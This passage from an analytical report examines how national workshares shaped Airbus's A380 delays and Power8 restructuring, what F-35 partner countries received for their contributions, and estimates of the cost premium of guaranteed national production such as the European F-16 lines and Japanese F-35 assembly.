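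Airbus announced three delays to the A380 in sixteen months. After the third, in October 2006, it expected to deliver 39 aircraft by the end of 2009 instead of the 107 originally planned, according to FlightGlobal's *Full A380 production will not be achieved until 2010*. EADS cut its profit forecast for 2006 to 2010 by €4.8 billion. It expected to earn about €2 billion of that later, but the other €2.8 billion was lost for good, FlightGlobal reported. The number of sales needed to break even rose from 250 to 420, according to Aviation Strategy's *Airbus* (2006).

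To fix the process, Airbus finished the first 25 aircraft largely by hand and planned to have a common design system ready from the 26th. For the first aircraft with redesigned harnesses, it temporarily dropped part of Béteille and Kracht's method. Hamburg sent the fuselage sections without wiring, and teams installed the harnesses after assembly in Toulouse, according to FlightGlobal.

### How much of this was due to the national division?

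The two countries' different computer programs were only part of the problem. Airbus also made several mistakes that an aircraft maker with all its factories in one city could have made. It let airlines customise their cabins heavily, and DW reported a spokesman as saying that the first 15 aircraft were all completely different from one another. It increased production while it was still testing and changing the design. It also used a lot of aluminium wire, which is lighter than copper but loses more length in a bend, and the model did not allow for this properly.

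Spanish offices also used version 4 of Catia, while French and British offices used version 5, according to Shelley's *What can go wrong when you give IT the large*. Version 4 was still usable, since Streiff included it among the proven tools he was installing at all the A380 sites. The damage came from combining incompatible systems and from a shared model that Airbus admitted it had introduced late, with staff who were still learning to use it.

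Airbus's division along national lines explains why the incompatibility lasted. Engineers in Hamburg could decline a chief executive's request about software, which would have been much harder for a department at headquarters. Aviation Strategy adds that Airbus gave Hamburg complex fuselage work partly to secure government loans from all four countries, even though the site had not done that kind of assembly before. When things went wrong, French union leaders accused the Germans of hiding the problem to save German jobs. Streiff refused to blame Hamburg and said Airbus as a whole had failed, but he also complained of "shadow hierarchies" left over from an unfinished integration.

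Boeing's experience with the 787 suggests that spreading work widely is difficult even without national guarantees. Boeing kept only about a third of the work on it and contracted out even the wing (Horng and Bozdogan, 2007, *Comparative Analysis of Supply Chain Management Practices by Boeing and Airbus*). In October 2006 *Aviation Strategy* cited the 787 as proof that distributed production could succeed, but by 2008 Boeing was having serious trouble with its suppliers. The A380's wiring would probably have caused delays in any company, but Airbus's separate national organisations let the faults build up for longer and made them harder to discuss honestly.

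### Power8 and the A350

Streiff resigned within days of announcing a restructuring plan called Power8, because EADS would not give him a free hand. His successor, Louis Gallois, was due to present the details in February 2007. The French and German shareholders then disagreed over who would make the advanced composite parts of Airbus's next aircraft, the A350, and EADS postponed the announcement, according to FlightGlobal's *National wrangling delays power8 restructuring plan*. The German chancellor and the French president discussed the plan at their regular meeting, and days later the EADS board approved it unanimously.

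Airbus said its final plan would remove 10,000 administrative and support posts over four years, half of them held by temporary staff and subcontractors. Gallois promised to preserve "the balance of the Airbus founding nations".

| | Stake in Airbus Industrie, 1999 | Posts to go under Power8 | Share of the four countries' cuts | A350 development work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | 37.9% | 3,700 | 42% | about 35% |
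| **France** | 37.9% | 3,200 | 36% | about 35% |
| **Britain** | 20% | 1,600 | 18% | about 20% |
| **Spain** | 4.2% | 400 | 4% | about 10% |

Airbus's central organisation was to lose the remaining 1,100 posts. The countries' shares of the cuts were close to their companies' stakes in the old consortium. This might only reflect the size of each national workforce, but the A350 figures are harder to explain that way. BAE Systems sold its 20 per cent of Airbus to EADS in 2006 for €2.75 billion, but Britain still received about 20 per cent of the A350's development. Britain most likely kept its share of the work without the stake that had once justified it because it was good at wings and its government was spending heavily on composite research. Spain's share of the development was more than twice its old stake.

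Airbus also planned to contract out about half of the A350's structural work, so these percentages show which country was responsible for the work, some of which could be done elsewhere. In another exchange, over assembly, Toulouse got the A350, including its cabin, while Hamburg got a third line for the A320 family and a promise that it would assemble the A320's successor.

Power8 changed who managed the work more than where it was done. It replaced eight national centres of excellence with four transnational ones, for the fuselage and cabin, the wing, the tail, and smaller structures. According to Airbus, the heads of the national companies kept their legal duties but lost any operational role. One manager could now impose the same tools on Hamburg and Toulouse, which addressed a central cause of the A380's trouble. But the wing centre still relied on the British plants at Filton and Broughton,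 along with sites in Toulouse and Bremen, so the old specialisation survived.

### Factories that were hard to sell

Goldman Sachs had estimated that Airbus needed to shed seven of its 16 European sites. Airbus tried to sell several to suppliers, but talks over the German sites collapsed in spring 2008, followed by those over the French ones. The German bidder blamed the exchange rate, since Airbus sells its aircraft in dollars and pays most of its costs in euros. The French bidder, Latécoère, had nearly finished raising the money. Its president partly blamed Airbus's wish for similar solutions in both countries, FlightGlobal reported, so the failure of the German sale had made the French one harder. One London analyst blamed "French nationalism" and expected the sale of Airbus's British wing-parts factory at Filton to succeed because the British government owned no part of Airbus or EADS.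 Airbus sold the factory to the British company GKN in 2009.

The unsold factories stayed in the group, and in 2022 Airbus brought most of them into two wholly owned subsidiaries, one French and one German. This is roughly the national pattern that Power8 was meant to end. Direct political control has weakened, because since 2013 the French, German and Spanish states have been shareholders without the right to name directors. But Airbus still has major plants in all four founding countries, and it has added sites in Canada, China and the United States.

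### Was the division worth it?

Defenders of the system reply that without it there would have been no Airbus to restructure, and the early history supports them. Most of the British government's money for the A300 was to go to Rolls-Royce for a new engine, and when the designers dropped that engine in 1968, the government withdrew. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor, so Airbus kept the British skills, but France and Germany had to split the costs without British government money. In 1978 France and Germany threatened to have the wings of the next aircraft built in Germany unless British Aerospace joined as a full partner with government backing. British Aerospace joined on those terms.

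Airbus also needed public money for a long time. Béteille reckoned that it needed at least 30 per cent of the market to cover its costs, and in the 1970s it went 16 months with almost no orders. The Los Angeles Times' *World Trade Organization faults European Union for aid to Airbus* (2010) reports that a World Trade Organization panel later found that Airbus could launch a series of its jets only because of subsidies. The panel was criticising the subsidies, but its finding also fits the defenders' case. If the aircraft depended on the subsidies and the subsidies depended on domestic work, then dividing the work helped make Airbus possible.

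By 2003 Airbus was set to deliver more airliners than Boeing for the first time, and it delivered a record 434 in 2006, during the A380 crisis (Airbus, 2007). The division of work doesn't fully explain this success. Airlines bought the A320 partly for its computerised flight controls, and they saved on training because pilots could move easily between Airbus models. The founders had also left day-to-day decisions to a small headquarters, which limited how often the governments could interfere.

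The case for dividing the work this way is therefore much stronger for the 1970s than for the A380. France and Germany needed partners who would keep paying through years of poor sales, and no European country had managed on its own to compete with the Americans. By 2000 Airbus had about half the market and could have survived moving some work between countries. But the governments had come to regard the work as theirs, and in 2006 Gallois was still reassuring the head of Hamburg's works council that he knew what moving anything to Toulouse would mean.

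## What do F-35 partner countries get for their money?

When the US Department of Defense invited allies to help develop the F-35, it asked them to pay for a level of membership and had their firms compete for contracts. It chose not to divide work on the aircraft among the countries in the way Airbus had. Its officials told GAO that earlier joint programmes, such as the Medium Extended Air Defense System, had run into cost and schedule problems because they focused on meeting workshare requirements.

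The Americans also had a commercial reason to want partners. Kapstein's *Capturing Fortress Europe* argues that collaboration was a way to win foreign customers, particularly in Western Europe, after US weapons budgets had fallen sharply. In 2003 the eight partners planned to buy 722 aircraft. At GAO's prices at the time, those would have cost very roughly $45 billion, about ten times what the partners were paying towards development. The orders therefore mattered far more to Lockheed Martin than the contributions did, and a partner could threaten to withhold its order.

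### Three levels of membership

| | Level | Cash | Total pledge | Original US target | Staff in programme office | Aircraft planned in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | 1 | $2,056m | $2,056m | about $2,500m | 10 | 150 |
| **Italy** | 2 | $1,028m | $1,028m | about $1,250m | 5 | 131 |
| **Netherlands** | 2 | $800m | $800m | about $1,250m | 3 | 85 |
| **Turkey** | 3 | $175m | $175m | $250m–$500m | 1 | 100 |
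| **Australia** | 3 | $144m | $150m | $250m–$500m | 1 | 100 |
| **Canada** | 3 | $100m | $150m | $250m–$500m | 1 | 60 |
| **Norway** | 3 | $122m | $125m | $250m–$500m | 1 | 48 |
| **Denmark** | 3 | $110m | $125m | $250m–$500m | 1 | 48 |

GAO gives two figures for four of these countries, and both are right. The lower one counts only cash, while the higher one includes contributions in kind, such as Denmark's loan of an F-16. Trimble, writing in *Flight International* in late 2003, gives a third figure for Canada, $175 million. He counts the $100 million in cash plus a $75 million fund that the Canadian government set up to help its own companies invest, which did not go to the programme. In another article, Trimble puts Turkey's contribution at $150 million. GAO's figure for Turkey, $175 million, is more reliable because GAO took its figures from the agreements.

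No partner paid as much towards development as the United States originally wanted. Britain signed first, for about four-fifths of its target, and the United States then lowered the other partners' targets in proportion. All of them except Italy paid less than the lowered target. The five level 3 countries each paid half a per cent of the development cost or less to join.

### What a level buys

Britain's payment bought influence over the design. British officials took part in the trade-offs between cost and performance and in choosing Lockheed Martin as the prime contractor, and they got British military needs into the aircraft's requirements. One of Britain's ten staff in the programme office was deputy director of the systems engineering team. A level 3 country had no direct vote on requirements, and its one person in the office had to both represent the government and work on a technical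 team.

The levels differed more in what a government could later do with the programme's information than in day-to-day access to it. By 2003 partner staff of every level could see most of the programme office's unclassified documents, although some were for Americans only. Britain could use the data for future work on any version of the F-35, including work of its own. Italy's defence ministry could do so for two of the three versions, and the Netherlands for the conventional version and the F-16. Level 3 countries could use the data only for the joint project.

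Partners could also avoid a charge that the United States normally adds to foreign sales to recover part of its development costs. The United States waived the charge in full for levels 1 and 2 and promised to consider a waiver for level 3 countries. Trimble puts the charge at $5 million to $7 million per aircraft. For the 48 aircraft Norway planned, a full waiver would have been worth $240 million to $336 million, when Norway had pledged only $125 million. The Netherlands would have recovered more than half its contribution. Only countries that bought the aircraft would get these savings, so partners also had a reason to place orders. The charge still exists, and the Pentagon's arms sales agency, DSCA, revised it in March 2024 in *Request to update Nonrecurring Cost Charge for F-35 A/B/C Aircraft and Engines* (2024).

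Partners would also receive a share of the levies on sales to other countries, which the Department of Defense thought could reach 1,500 to 3,000 aircraft. They would get their own aircraft before those customers, in an order that depended on how much they had contributed. Israel and Singapore chose a cheaper arrangement that cost each about $50 million. They could request studies of their own requirements and ask to buy a version of the aircraft. However, they had no staff in the programme office, and Lockheed Martin did not help their firms find work as it did for partners.

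### Who decides what is best value

The Department of Defense let Lockheed Martin and the other main contractors choose their suppliers. Lockheed Martin told GAO that it judged suppliers on cost, schedule, technical quality, weight and performance, regardless of their country. It sometimes waived competition for "heritage" suppliers, firms it had long worked with. This probably favoured American companies, since most of the partner countries' firms were new to Lockheed Martin.

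A government unhappy with the outcome could complain to the Department of Defense, which described itself as a "court of appeals". The department had some power over Lockheed Martin because the company's development contract had no basic fee, only an award of up to almost $2.5 billion that depended on the programme office's judgement of its performance. For six months from November 2002, the office made opportunities for partner firms one of its criteria. But GAO found that the office had not checked whether the competitions were producing competitive results.

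### GAO's warnings in 2003

GAO worried that the United States would have to pay for almost any further increase in development costs. But if a partner refused to pay a fair share, the United States could reduce that partner's income from levies in the next phase, deny a level 3 country its waiver, or exclude the partner from that phase. Partners also had to pay for anything only they wanted, such as fitting their own weapons, and had little protection against a higher purchase price or a delay. Britain, for example, was designing an aircraft carrier for 2012 around the F-35 but did not control the aircraft's schedule.

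Export licensing was a more immediate problem for the partners' firms. An American company needs government permission to give sensitive technical data to a foreign one, even if the foreign firm only needs the data to prepare a bid. The programme needed more than 400 such authorisations and amendments before full development began, and Lockheed Martin expected to need over 1,000 for the next phase. One partner government told GAO that some American companies avoided foreign bidders because of the paperwork, and that some of its own firms could not get a licence before the deadline, which Lockheed Martin usually set at 30 days.

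The US government tried to solve this with a single "global project authorization", which let American companies share certain unclassified data with more than 200 partner suppliers. The State Department approved it in October 2002, but companies' concerns about liability delayed its use until the following March. The first agreement under it was approved in four working days. However, the authorization excluded stealth, radar and propulsion, so the most attractive work still needed separate licences. Trimble reported that it covered only about a third of bidding opportunities and that companies had used it 20 times by mid-October 2003. American regulators also tried to stop BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin from exchanging data on vertical landing, and a Lockheed Martin manager had to explain that the data was coming into the United States.

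Partners had thus bought a right to compete that their firms often could not use. By Lockheed Martin's account, seven of the eight had also joined after it had awarded 95 per cent of the major system contracts to American or British suppliers. An editorial in *Flight International* mostly blamed firms that were used to governments finding work for them, but it also suggested that the programme would do better to sign up countries and secure export licences before opening the bidding.

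### Complaints and "strategic best value"

Italy had pledged over $1 billion and had received few important contracts in return. In October 2003 Lockheed Martin held a course in Rome on how to bid, where an instructor went through a request for proposals line by line and compared winning bids with losing ones. The Italian companies had 30 days to design a product and describe it in English in an unfamiliar format. They were used to discussing the price with a customer in person, and they asked why they couldn't just negotiate.

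Denmark and Norway had also complained by the middle of that year, according to Lewis. Norway was reconsidering its participation, and even Britain was concerned about how little technology the Americans were passing on, as *Flight International* reported. Some of this was probably a negotiating tactic, since a partner that seemed satisfied had no reason to expect a better offer. But almost every partner complained about the quality of the work, including those whose firms were winning contracts.

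Lockheed Martin and the programme office responded in 2003 with "strategic best value". An F-35 contractor would choose a company in a particular partner country without competition and set targets for price, schedule and quality. The work was to be simple and low-risk, usually making parts to someone else's drawings. Under a second scheme, the contractors would name firms in partner countries as additional suppliers, to be used once production exceeded the capacity of American factories, perhaps in 2008 or later. Lockheed Martin's Mike Cosentino said the purpose was to get every partner's industry to a minimum level "so we can get the programme sold".

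Lockheed Martin calculated what each country needed to recover its investment and then looked for work to match. In practice this was a small quota, although the agreements set no percentage. ESA does much the same, but F-35 partners had no rule entitling them to work and had to rely on Lockheed Martin's wish to sell aircraft.

Strategic best value also began slowly, with only one contract signed by late October 2003. Objections from American industry had limited the scheme to simple manufacturing. Bob Haskell, who managed Lockheed Martin's work with Italy and Turkey, said it made up a "very, very small fraction" of awards but could have a large political effect.

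The partners had more leverage in 2006, when they had to decide whether to sign an agreement covering production and support for the rest of the programme. Warwick wrote that the work on offer would be a key factor in their decisions. Lockheed Martin's Tom Burbage told a Canadian parliamentary committee that all nine countries signed (openparliament.ca). Signing did not commit a government to buy the aircraft, so partners could still withhold orders.

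### Contributions compared with contracts

Britain did best by a wide margin. The British government and industry commonly put the country's share at about 15 per cent of each F-35 by value. Britain paid 6.2 per cent of the development cost as GAO counted it in 2003, and its planned 150 aircraft were 4.7 per cent of the total. Its share of the work was therefore more than twice its share of either the development cost or the aircraft. ESA's rules would shift work from a member in that position to the other members.

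The contribution does not explain this. BAE Systems was already on Lockheed Martin's team, and Rolls-Royce is the only maker of the lift system that lets one version of the aircraft land vertically. Italy paid half as much as Britain and spent 2003 asking for contracts. The split of work in an individual order can also differ a good deal from the headline share. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy funds long lead parts for 11 F-35 fighters* describes a contract in which 9 per cent of the work went to BAE's site at Warton and 4 per cent to Cameri in Italy, where Italy paid for its own assembly line.

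Canada was the early success among the small contributors. By October 2003, 18 Canadian companies had won 45 contracts worth $150 million, as much as the country had pledged in total. In the first 18 months they won 41 of the 99 competitions they entered. Canada joined in February 2002, several months before most other partners. A government agency matched Canadian firms to upcoming contracts, and the investment fund lent them money on easy terms. They also had an exemption from some American export rules that no other partner had until Britain secured one in 2003. Australia made the same total pledge but joined in October 2002, and its firms had won much less.

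Forecasts from the same period were much larger. A study that the Department of Defense commissioned from the consultancy First Equity estimated that Canada's contracts could be worth $3.9 billion if they continued into production. It put Britain's return at 2,114 per cent of its investment, or over $40 billion. The Canadian forecast was near the bottom of the range that the Canadian government had hoped for, which was $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion.

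Australia's official total suggests that forecasts of a few billion dollars for a small partner were not absurd. Forecast International's *Tariffs, Trust, and the F-35* (2025) reports that Australian companies had won more than A$5 billion of F-35 work by April 2025. That was about US$3 billion, or some 20 times what Australia had pledged towards the aircraft's development. But the total took more than two decades to reach, and it is revenue, most of which the firms will have spent on wages and materials.

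Comparing these totals with development contributions also makes the partnership look like a better deal than it was, because most of the contracts are for production, which governments pay for when they buy aircraft. It is fairer to compare a country's share of the production work with its share of the purchases. Britain's share of the work was well above its share of the purchases planned in 2003. The Australian total can't be used for this comparison because it combines development, production and support, and doesn't show other countries' shares.

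### Turkey's removal

The agreements let most partners withdraw from development if they got too little work, but the first partner to leave, Turkey, left because the United States expelled it. The expulsion came in July 2019, days after Turkey began to take delivery of the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The American government feared that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35.

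Turkish companies were making more than 900 parts, including sections of the centre fuselage, landing-gear components and cockpit displays. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that moving this work would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in expected work over the life of the programme. It had planned to buy 100 aircraft, and none had left the United States.

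Lord hoped to complete the move by March 2020, but the Pentagon let existing contracts run on, and Turkish parts continued to go into new aircraft until 2022. Turkey's place in the supply chain therefore had some value, since replacing it cost about three times what Turkey had contributed to development, and the United States kept buying from Turkish factories for more than two years after declaring Turkey unfit to own the aircraft. But the work didn't prevent Turkey's expulsion, because American officials decided that the military secret mattered more than the extra cost. The programme kept producing aircraft while it looked for new suppliers.

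Turkey had no comparable way to replace what it lost. It could keep its machine tools and trained workers, but only one customer buys F-35 centre fuselages.

### Canada's review

Canada joined the F-35's development phase 21 years before it ordered the aircraft. A Conservative government announced in 2010 that it would buy 65 F-35s. The Liberals won the 2015 election after promising not to buy them, then held a competition that the F-35 won. In a leaked scorecard from 2021, the F-35 got 95 per cent for military capability and Saab's Gripen got 33 per cent, according to CityNews' *Ottawa won't say if it penalized Gripen jets in 2021 analysis* (2026). Canada signed an agreement for 88 aircraft in 2023. It remained a partner throughout, so Canadian firms could compete for F-35 work even though their government might never buy the aircraft.

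Prime Minister Mark Carney put Canada's F-35 order under review in March 2025, during President Trump's trade war and after Trump had talked of annexing Canada. The expected cost had also risen from C$19 billion to C$27.7 billion (El Español, *Canadá recibe sus primeros F-35 de Lockheed Martin*, 2026). The review was due to end in autumn 2025. Canada received its first two jets in October 2026, at a training base in Arizona, and the government told parliament on 23 November that it was still reviewing the purchase (Gunn Reid, *First F-35 won't reach Cold Lake until late 2028*, 2026). It had committed money to only the first 16 jets.

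Saab has used the delay to offer Canada the kind of guaranteed work that the F-35 partnership rules out. El Español's *Saab se alía con la industria canadiense* (2026) describes a plan for a final assembly line in Canada and up to 12,600 direct and indirect jobs, in partnership with the Canadian companies IMP, Magellan Aerospace and CAE. Saab wants an order for at least 40 aircraft in return. The job figure comes from the seller, so it deserves some suspicion. Still, Canada is seriously considering a guaranteed factory instead, even though its firms adapted to competition better than those of any other partner.

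Carney opened the review because of a quarrel with Washington, and dissatisfaction with the work is unlikely to have been the main reason. The value of Canadian firms' contracts did not stop him, though it may have made him slower to cancel. Defence minister David McGuinty said on 29 October 2026 that the government was considering industrial benefits among other factors, but CityNews' *Canada still reviewing F-35 purchase after RCAF received its first jets* (2026) reported no assurance from him about the F-35 contracts that Canadian firms already hold.

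A smaller order would not necessarily end those contracts, because they are between companies. Osborn argues in *Canada May be "Off the Fence" & Going F-35* that choosing the F-35 protected Canadian firms' existing roles and let them compete for work across the worldwide fleet. The risk is probably greater for future contracts. Lockheed Martin has directed work to partners to sell aircraft, and it would have less reason to do that for a country that had bought Gripens.

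### Software, parts and permission

An F-35 needs regular updates to its mission data, the files that help it recognise threats such as enemy radars. Britain and Australia wanted their own ability to reprogram their aircraft. A US Navy contract reported by AFCEA provides a production and test line to support these "sovereign" capabilities, with 65 per cent of the work in Florida and 35 per cent in Texas. Even Britain, the only level 1 partner, therefore relies on work in the United States for this capability.

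The United States planned for this kind of control from the beginning. In 2003 it was already changing the design of partners' aircraft to protect secret technology. The programme's international director, Jon Schreiber, said that the changes made no significant difference in combat but that American disclosure rules prevented him from describing them, so the partners had to take his word for it. They also needed American approval to get the data for maintaining a stealth aircraft at home.

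This dependence worries governments more when they distrust Washington. In 2025 Trump mused about giving allies jets with limited capabilities, and Lloyd Axworthy, a former Canadian foreign minister, has warned that Washington controls the F-35's software, according to CityNews' *Canada receives its first F-35 jets from U.S* (2026). A partner's factories give it little protection against this. If the partner stopped delivering parts, the United States could pay other firms to make them, as it did after removing Turkey from the programme. But if the United States withheld software, spare parts or permission to use technical data, the partner could not turn to another supplier. A country that hosted a compute site for a joint AGI project might be in a similar position if another government controlled the software and the supply of chips.

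Buying Saab's Gripen would reduce Canada's dependence on the United States but not end it. The Gripen's engine, the General Electric F414, is an American design, so Canada would need to comply with US export controls to keep the aircraft flying. The United States has also warned that giving up the F-35 could affect cooperation in NORAD, the command through which the two countries defend North American airspace.

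## How much does guaranteed national work cost?

Saab's offer to Canada includes an assembly line, which Canada would have to pay for, most likely through the price of the aircraft. The *cost premium* is the extra cost of doing work in a guaranteed place rather than where it would be cheapest. Estimates for fighter aircraft range from roughly nothing to about half the price, and much of that range comes from differences in what analysts counted.

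### Why the premium is hard to measure

There is no version of the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft shared by Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain, built without workshares. To estimate how much they added to its cost, an analyst has to compare it with a hypothetical national aircraft, or with a real one that differs in other ways. National projects also tend to be less ambitious. Hunter, Sanders and Cohen (2016) observe in *Designing and Managing Successful International Joint Development Programs*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, that countries often collaborate because a weapon is too complex for any one of their industries. A weapon that complex would probably overrun its budget even without workshares.

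Customers who want different things also raise costs, even when they all belong to one country. The F-35 comes in three versions for three American services, and its planners hoped to keep 80 per cent of the design common to all of them, according to Di Domenico's *International Armament Cooperative Programs* (2006). For reasons that had little to do with sharing work among countries, the vertical-landing version later had such serious problems in testing that the Pentagon tested it separately from the other two and put it on a kind of probation.

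Working across a border can cost money too, even without a quota. A British company, VSEL, developed the M777 howitzer, which at first had only American customers. VSEL struggled to adapt to American engineering procedures, and Hunter and colleagues report that the resulting reorganisation added $43 million and 21 months.

Europe's joint and national programmes both have a reputation for being slow. In *Multinational Coproduction of Military Aerospace Systems*, a study by the research organisation RAND, Rich, Stanley and colleagues (1981) looked at many of both and found it hard to separate the delays caused by involving more countries from those caused by the way European governments bought weapons in general. The best evidence on guaranteed work therefore comes from cases where factories in different countries made the same product to the same design.

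### The square-root rule

According to a rule of thumb associated with the British defence economist Keith Hartley, if one country could develop an aircraft alone for a cost *C*, *n* countries developing it together will spend *C* × √*n*. If they split the bill equally, each pays *C* ÷ √*n*. With four partners, the total cost doubles and each partner pays half of what it would have paid alone.

| Equal partners | Total cost | Each partner pays | Each would pay if collaboration were free |
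|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | €10.0bn | €10.0bn | €10.0bn |
| **2** | €14.1bn | €7.1bn | €5.0bn |
| **4** | €20.0bn | €5.0bn | €2.5bn |
| **9** | €30.0bn | €3.3bn | €1.1bn |

These illustrative figures show why a finance ministry and an auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same four-nation project. The ministry has saved €5 billion compared with going it alone, while the auditor can point to €10 billion of extra spending across the whole project.

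The rule does not account for the size of each partner, so it is a poor guide when the partners are unequal. Suppose a fifth country joins the four-nation project and pays only 2 per cent of the cost. Under the rule, the total would rise to €22.4 billion. The newcomer would pay about €0.4 billion of that, and the original four would pay €1.9 billion more than before. For the F-35, with nine countries, the rule implies that development cost three times what it would have cost the United States alone. The United States was paying about 86 per cent, so it would have spent 2.6 times the solo cost, which the Pentagon seems unlikely to have accepted.

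The evidence for the rule is thin, and some of Hartley's own results are hard to reconcile with it. In 2012 he linked the number of partners to inefficiency. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested the link and found no evidence that more partners made development take longer. A comparison of Airbus with Boeing gave a similar result. Hartley and Braddon had few projects to study and acknowledged problems with the data. They also tested time rather than cost, so costs might still rise with the number of partners as the rule predicts. But a project that employs thousands of engineers usually costs more the longer it runs, so it would be surprising if costs doubled with no effect on the schedule.

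Even if the rule were accurate, it would include the cost of everything that goes wrong when governments collaborate, such as slow decisions and conflicting requirements, so it can't be used to work out the cost of workshares alone.

### The F-16 in Europe

In 1975 Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway agreed to buy 348 F-16 fighters from the United States. They had also considered French and Swedish aircraft, and the chance to build part of the F-16 themselves was almost certainly a dominant factor in their choice, according to Rich and colleagues. The agreement promised their industries work worth:

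- 40 per cent of the value of the four countries' own 348 aircraft
- 10 per cent of the value of the 650 aircraft the US Air Force was buying
- 15 per cent of the value of any F-16s sold to other countries

If every aircraft costs the same, the first two promises are worth about 204 aircraft, or a little over 58 per cent of what the Europeans were buying. To get all their money back as work, they would have needed sales of roughly 960 more F-16s to other countries. The promise also depended on European firms offering "reasonably competitive" terms, a phrase the agreement did not define.

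As a result, the F-16 had three final assembly lines. General Dynamics, the American designer, assembled the US Air Force's 650 aircraft in Texas, and a Dutch line and a Belgian line assembled 174 each. Factories on both sides of the Atlantic made many of the same parts.

#### What a second and third line do to the hours

Workers get faster as they repeat a job. Rich and colleagues illustrate the cost of splitting production with a 75 per cent learning curve, where the hours per aircraft fall by a quarter each time the number built doubles. Total hours on one line then grow roughly in proportion to the number of aircraft raised to the power of 0.585.

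One line building all 998 aircraft would need about 57 units of work on this scale. If the aircraft are split between one line building 650 and two lines building 174 each, the first needs 44 units and the others about 20.5 each, or 85 in all. Three lines therefore need about 50 per cent more hours than one, the figure Rich and colleagues give. This is the theoretical worst case, because it assumes the Dutch and Belgian workers learn nothing from the Texans. In practice a second factory usually starts with some of the first one's experience, although it may then improve more slowly.

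#### The premium for the European buyers

Rich and colleagues estimated that the arrangement cost the four European governments 34 per cent more than buying all 348 aircraft from Texas. The comparison assumes that the Europeans would have paid the average price over a production run of 998 aircraft. The gap would have been 19 per cent if they had bought the first 348, which would have cost more because workers were still learning, and 44 per cent if they had bought the last 348. Neither was practical, because taking the first 348 would have delayed deliveries to the US Air Force too long, and waiting for the last 348 would have delayed deliveries to the Europeans.

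The 34 per cent figure is ambiguous. In the study's text, it is the extra cost over a direct purchase, but in a table it is the saving from a direct purchase, as a share of what the Europeans actually paid. If the table is right, a direct purchase would have cost 66 for every 100 the Europeans paid, so the premium was 52 per cent. Before the contracts were signed, European officials had expected a premium of 10 to 30 per cent, which was probably too optimistic on either reading.

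On the lower reading, about $25 of every $100 that the Europeans spent on the aircraft was premium, and they were promised $58 of work in return. They therefore paid a premium of about 44 cents for each dollar of promised work. A government could reasonably think that a good price for a new industry, but it looks expensive as a way to create ordinary jobs, since the workers and machines had other uses.

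Inexperienced suppliers account for part of the premium. Excluding the effects of production-run length and administrative charges, European firms could match American prices on only about a third of the airframe and electronics parts analysed, mostly the cheaper ones. The airframe parts they made competitively cost, on average, a tenth as much as the other airframe parts.

American contractors' charges and purchasing rules also raised costs. When a European firm supplied a part through an American contractor, the contractor added a "loading", a charge averaging 34 per cent, for managing the work and checking its quality. For example, the Dutch truck maker DAF made landing gear as a subcontractor to the American firm Menasco, which made the same landing gear itself. Because of this charge, General Dynamics would have paid more for DAF's version even if the two had cost the same to make. Several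 of the smaller European firms said that following American purchasing rules raised their own costs by as much as 30 per cent.

#### The premium for the US Air Force

The US Air Force paid much less for the arrangement. Two official estimates put the extra cost of its 650 aircraft at $142 million and $190 million in 1975 dollars, or 4 to 5 per cent of the programme. In the lower estimate, European subcontracts added $207 million to the cost of the airframe and its electronics, but longer production runs in Texas saved $184 million in labour and overheads. The four governments paid the US Treasury about $164 million towards the F-16's development costs, which roughly offset the Air Force's extra cost.

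These estimates use a different baseline from the European one. They assume that without the programme, the Europeans would have bought no F-16s. If the Europeans had instead bought the same aircraft directly from the Texas factory, the Americans would have had the longer production runs without the more expensive parts. Rich and colleagues chose their baseline because European governments were becoming less willing to buy weapons directly. The choice is fair, but it makes the small American premium depend on a political judgement about what the Europeans would otherwise have done.

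The saving from longer production runs could also disappear once the original sale was complete. The US Air Force was considering buying another 738 aircraft, and it had no obligation to share their production with Europe. The aircraft would have cost $2.86 billion with European participation on the same terms and $2.62 billion without it, a premium of about 9 per cent. Rich and colleagues suggested keeping only the European suppliers that could compete on price.

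#### Some value in duplication

The spare capacity helped when a European supplier got into trouble. The parent of the Belgian firm that made rear fuselages went bankrupt in 1977, and its successor fell behind schedule. General Dynamics took back 17 fuselages meant for American aircraft and built them in Texas. Pratt & Whitney, which supplied the engine, also took back production of a gearbox after ending its contract with a struggling Danish firm. By late 1980 the programme had met eight of its ten main milestones on time or early. The premium would have been lower if General Dynamics had closed its own production of these parts in Texas, but the Belgian bankruptcy could then have stopped production of the American aircraft.

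The guarantee was harder to keep than the schedule. By early 1981 the Americans had placed work worth nearly 52 per cent of what the Europeans were paying, against the promised 58. Belgium had received work worth well over 70 per cent of its own payments and the Netherlands a little over 50. Norway and Denmark, which had no aircraft industries of their own, had received just over 40 and 33 per cent. Managers tried to correct the imbalance with orders for spare parts, engine work and training devices, although the agreement promised a share only to the four countries as a group.

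This is probably the best available measurement of what guaranteed work costs, because the Europeans used the American design instead of redesigning it by committee. However, the price of a direct purchase is an estimate, and the European prices came from contracts signed before most of the work was done. Some governments also helped their firms pay for new equipment, so the true premium may have been higher.

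### Assembling the F-35 in Japan and Italy

Japan provides a narrower test. It bought the F-35 as a customer and had Mitsubishi Heavy Industries assemble aircraft in Nagoya from components made abroad. These aircraft have the same design and parts as those from Texas, so they differ almost only in where they were assembled.

In 2018 a source at Japan's procurement agency said that an F-35 assembled in Nagoya cost over $30 million more than one from the United States. The Diplomat (2019) reported that budget documents put the aircraft in one batch of six at around $120 million each, so the premium was about a third of the American price. The defence publication ADBR also puts the premium at more than 30 per cent. Late in 2018 the government decided to stop assembling the aircraft in Japan.

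Japan changed its mind and continued assembling F-35As at home after Mitsubishi overhauled the process. The Diplomat's *Japan to Continue Assembling F-35A Fighter Jets at Home* (2020) reports that the defence ministry then expected an aircraft assembled in Nagoya to cost 9.37 billion yen, compared with 9.42 billion for an imported one. In July 2020, the ministry confirmed that local production had become cheaper than importing (Grevatt, 2020).

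In the official comparisons, the premium of a third disappeared in about a year. Workers do learn, but the accounting may explain more of the change. The plant cost about $1 billion, or about $26 million for each of the 38 aircraft that Japan first planned to assemble there. That is most of the original $30 million premium. It isn't clear whether either comparison included the plant. If the first did and the second did not, most of the improvement came from excluding the plant's cost.

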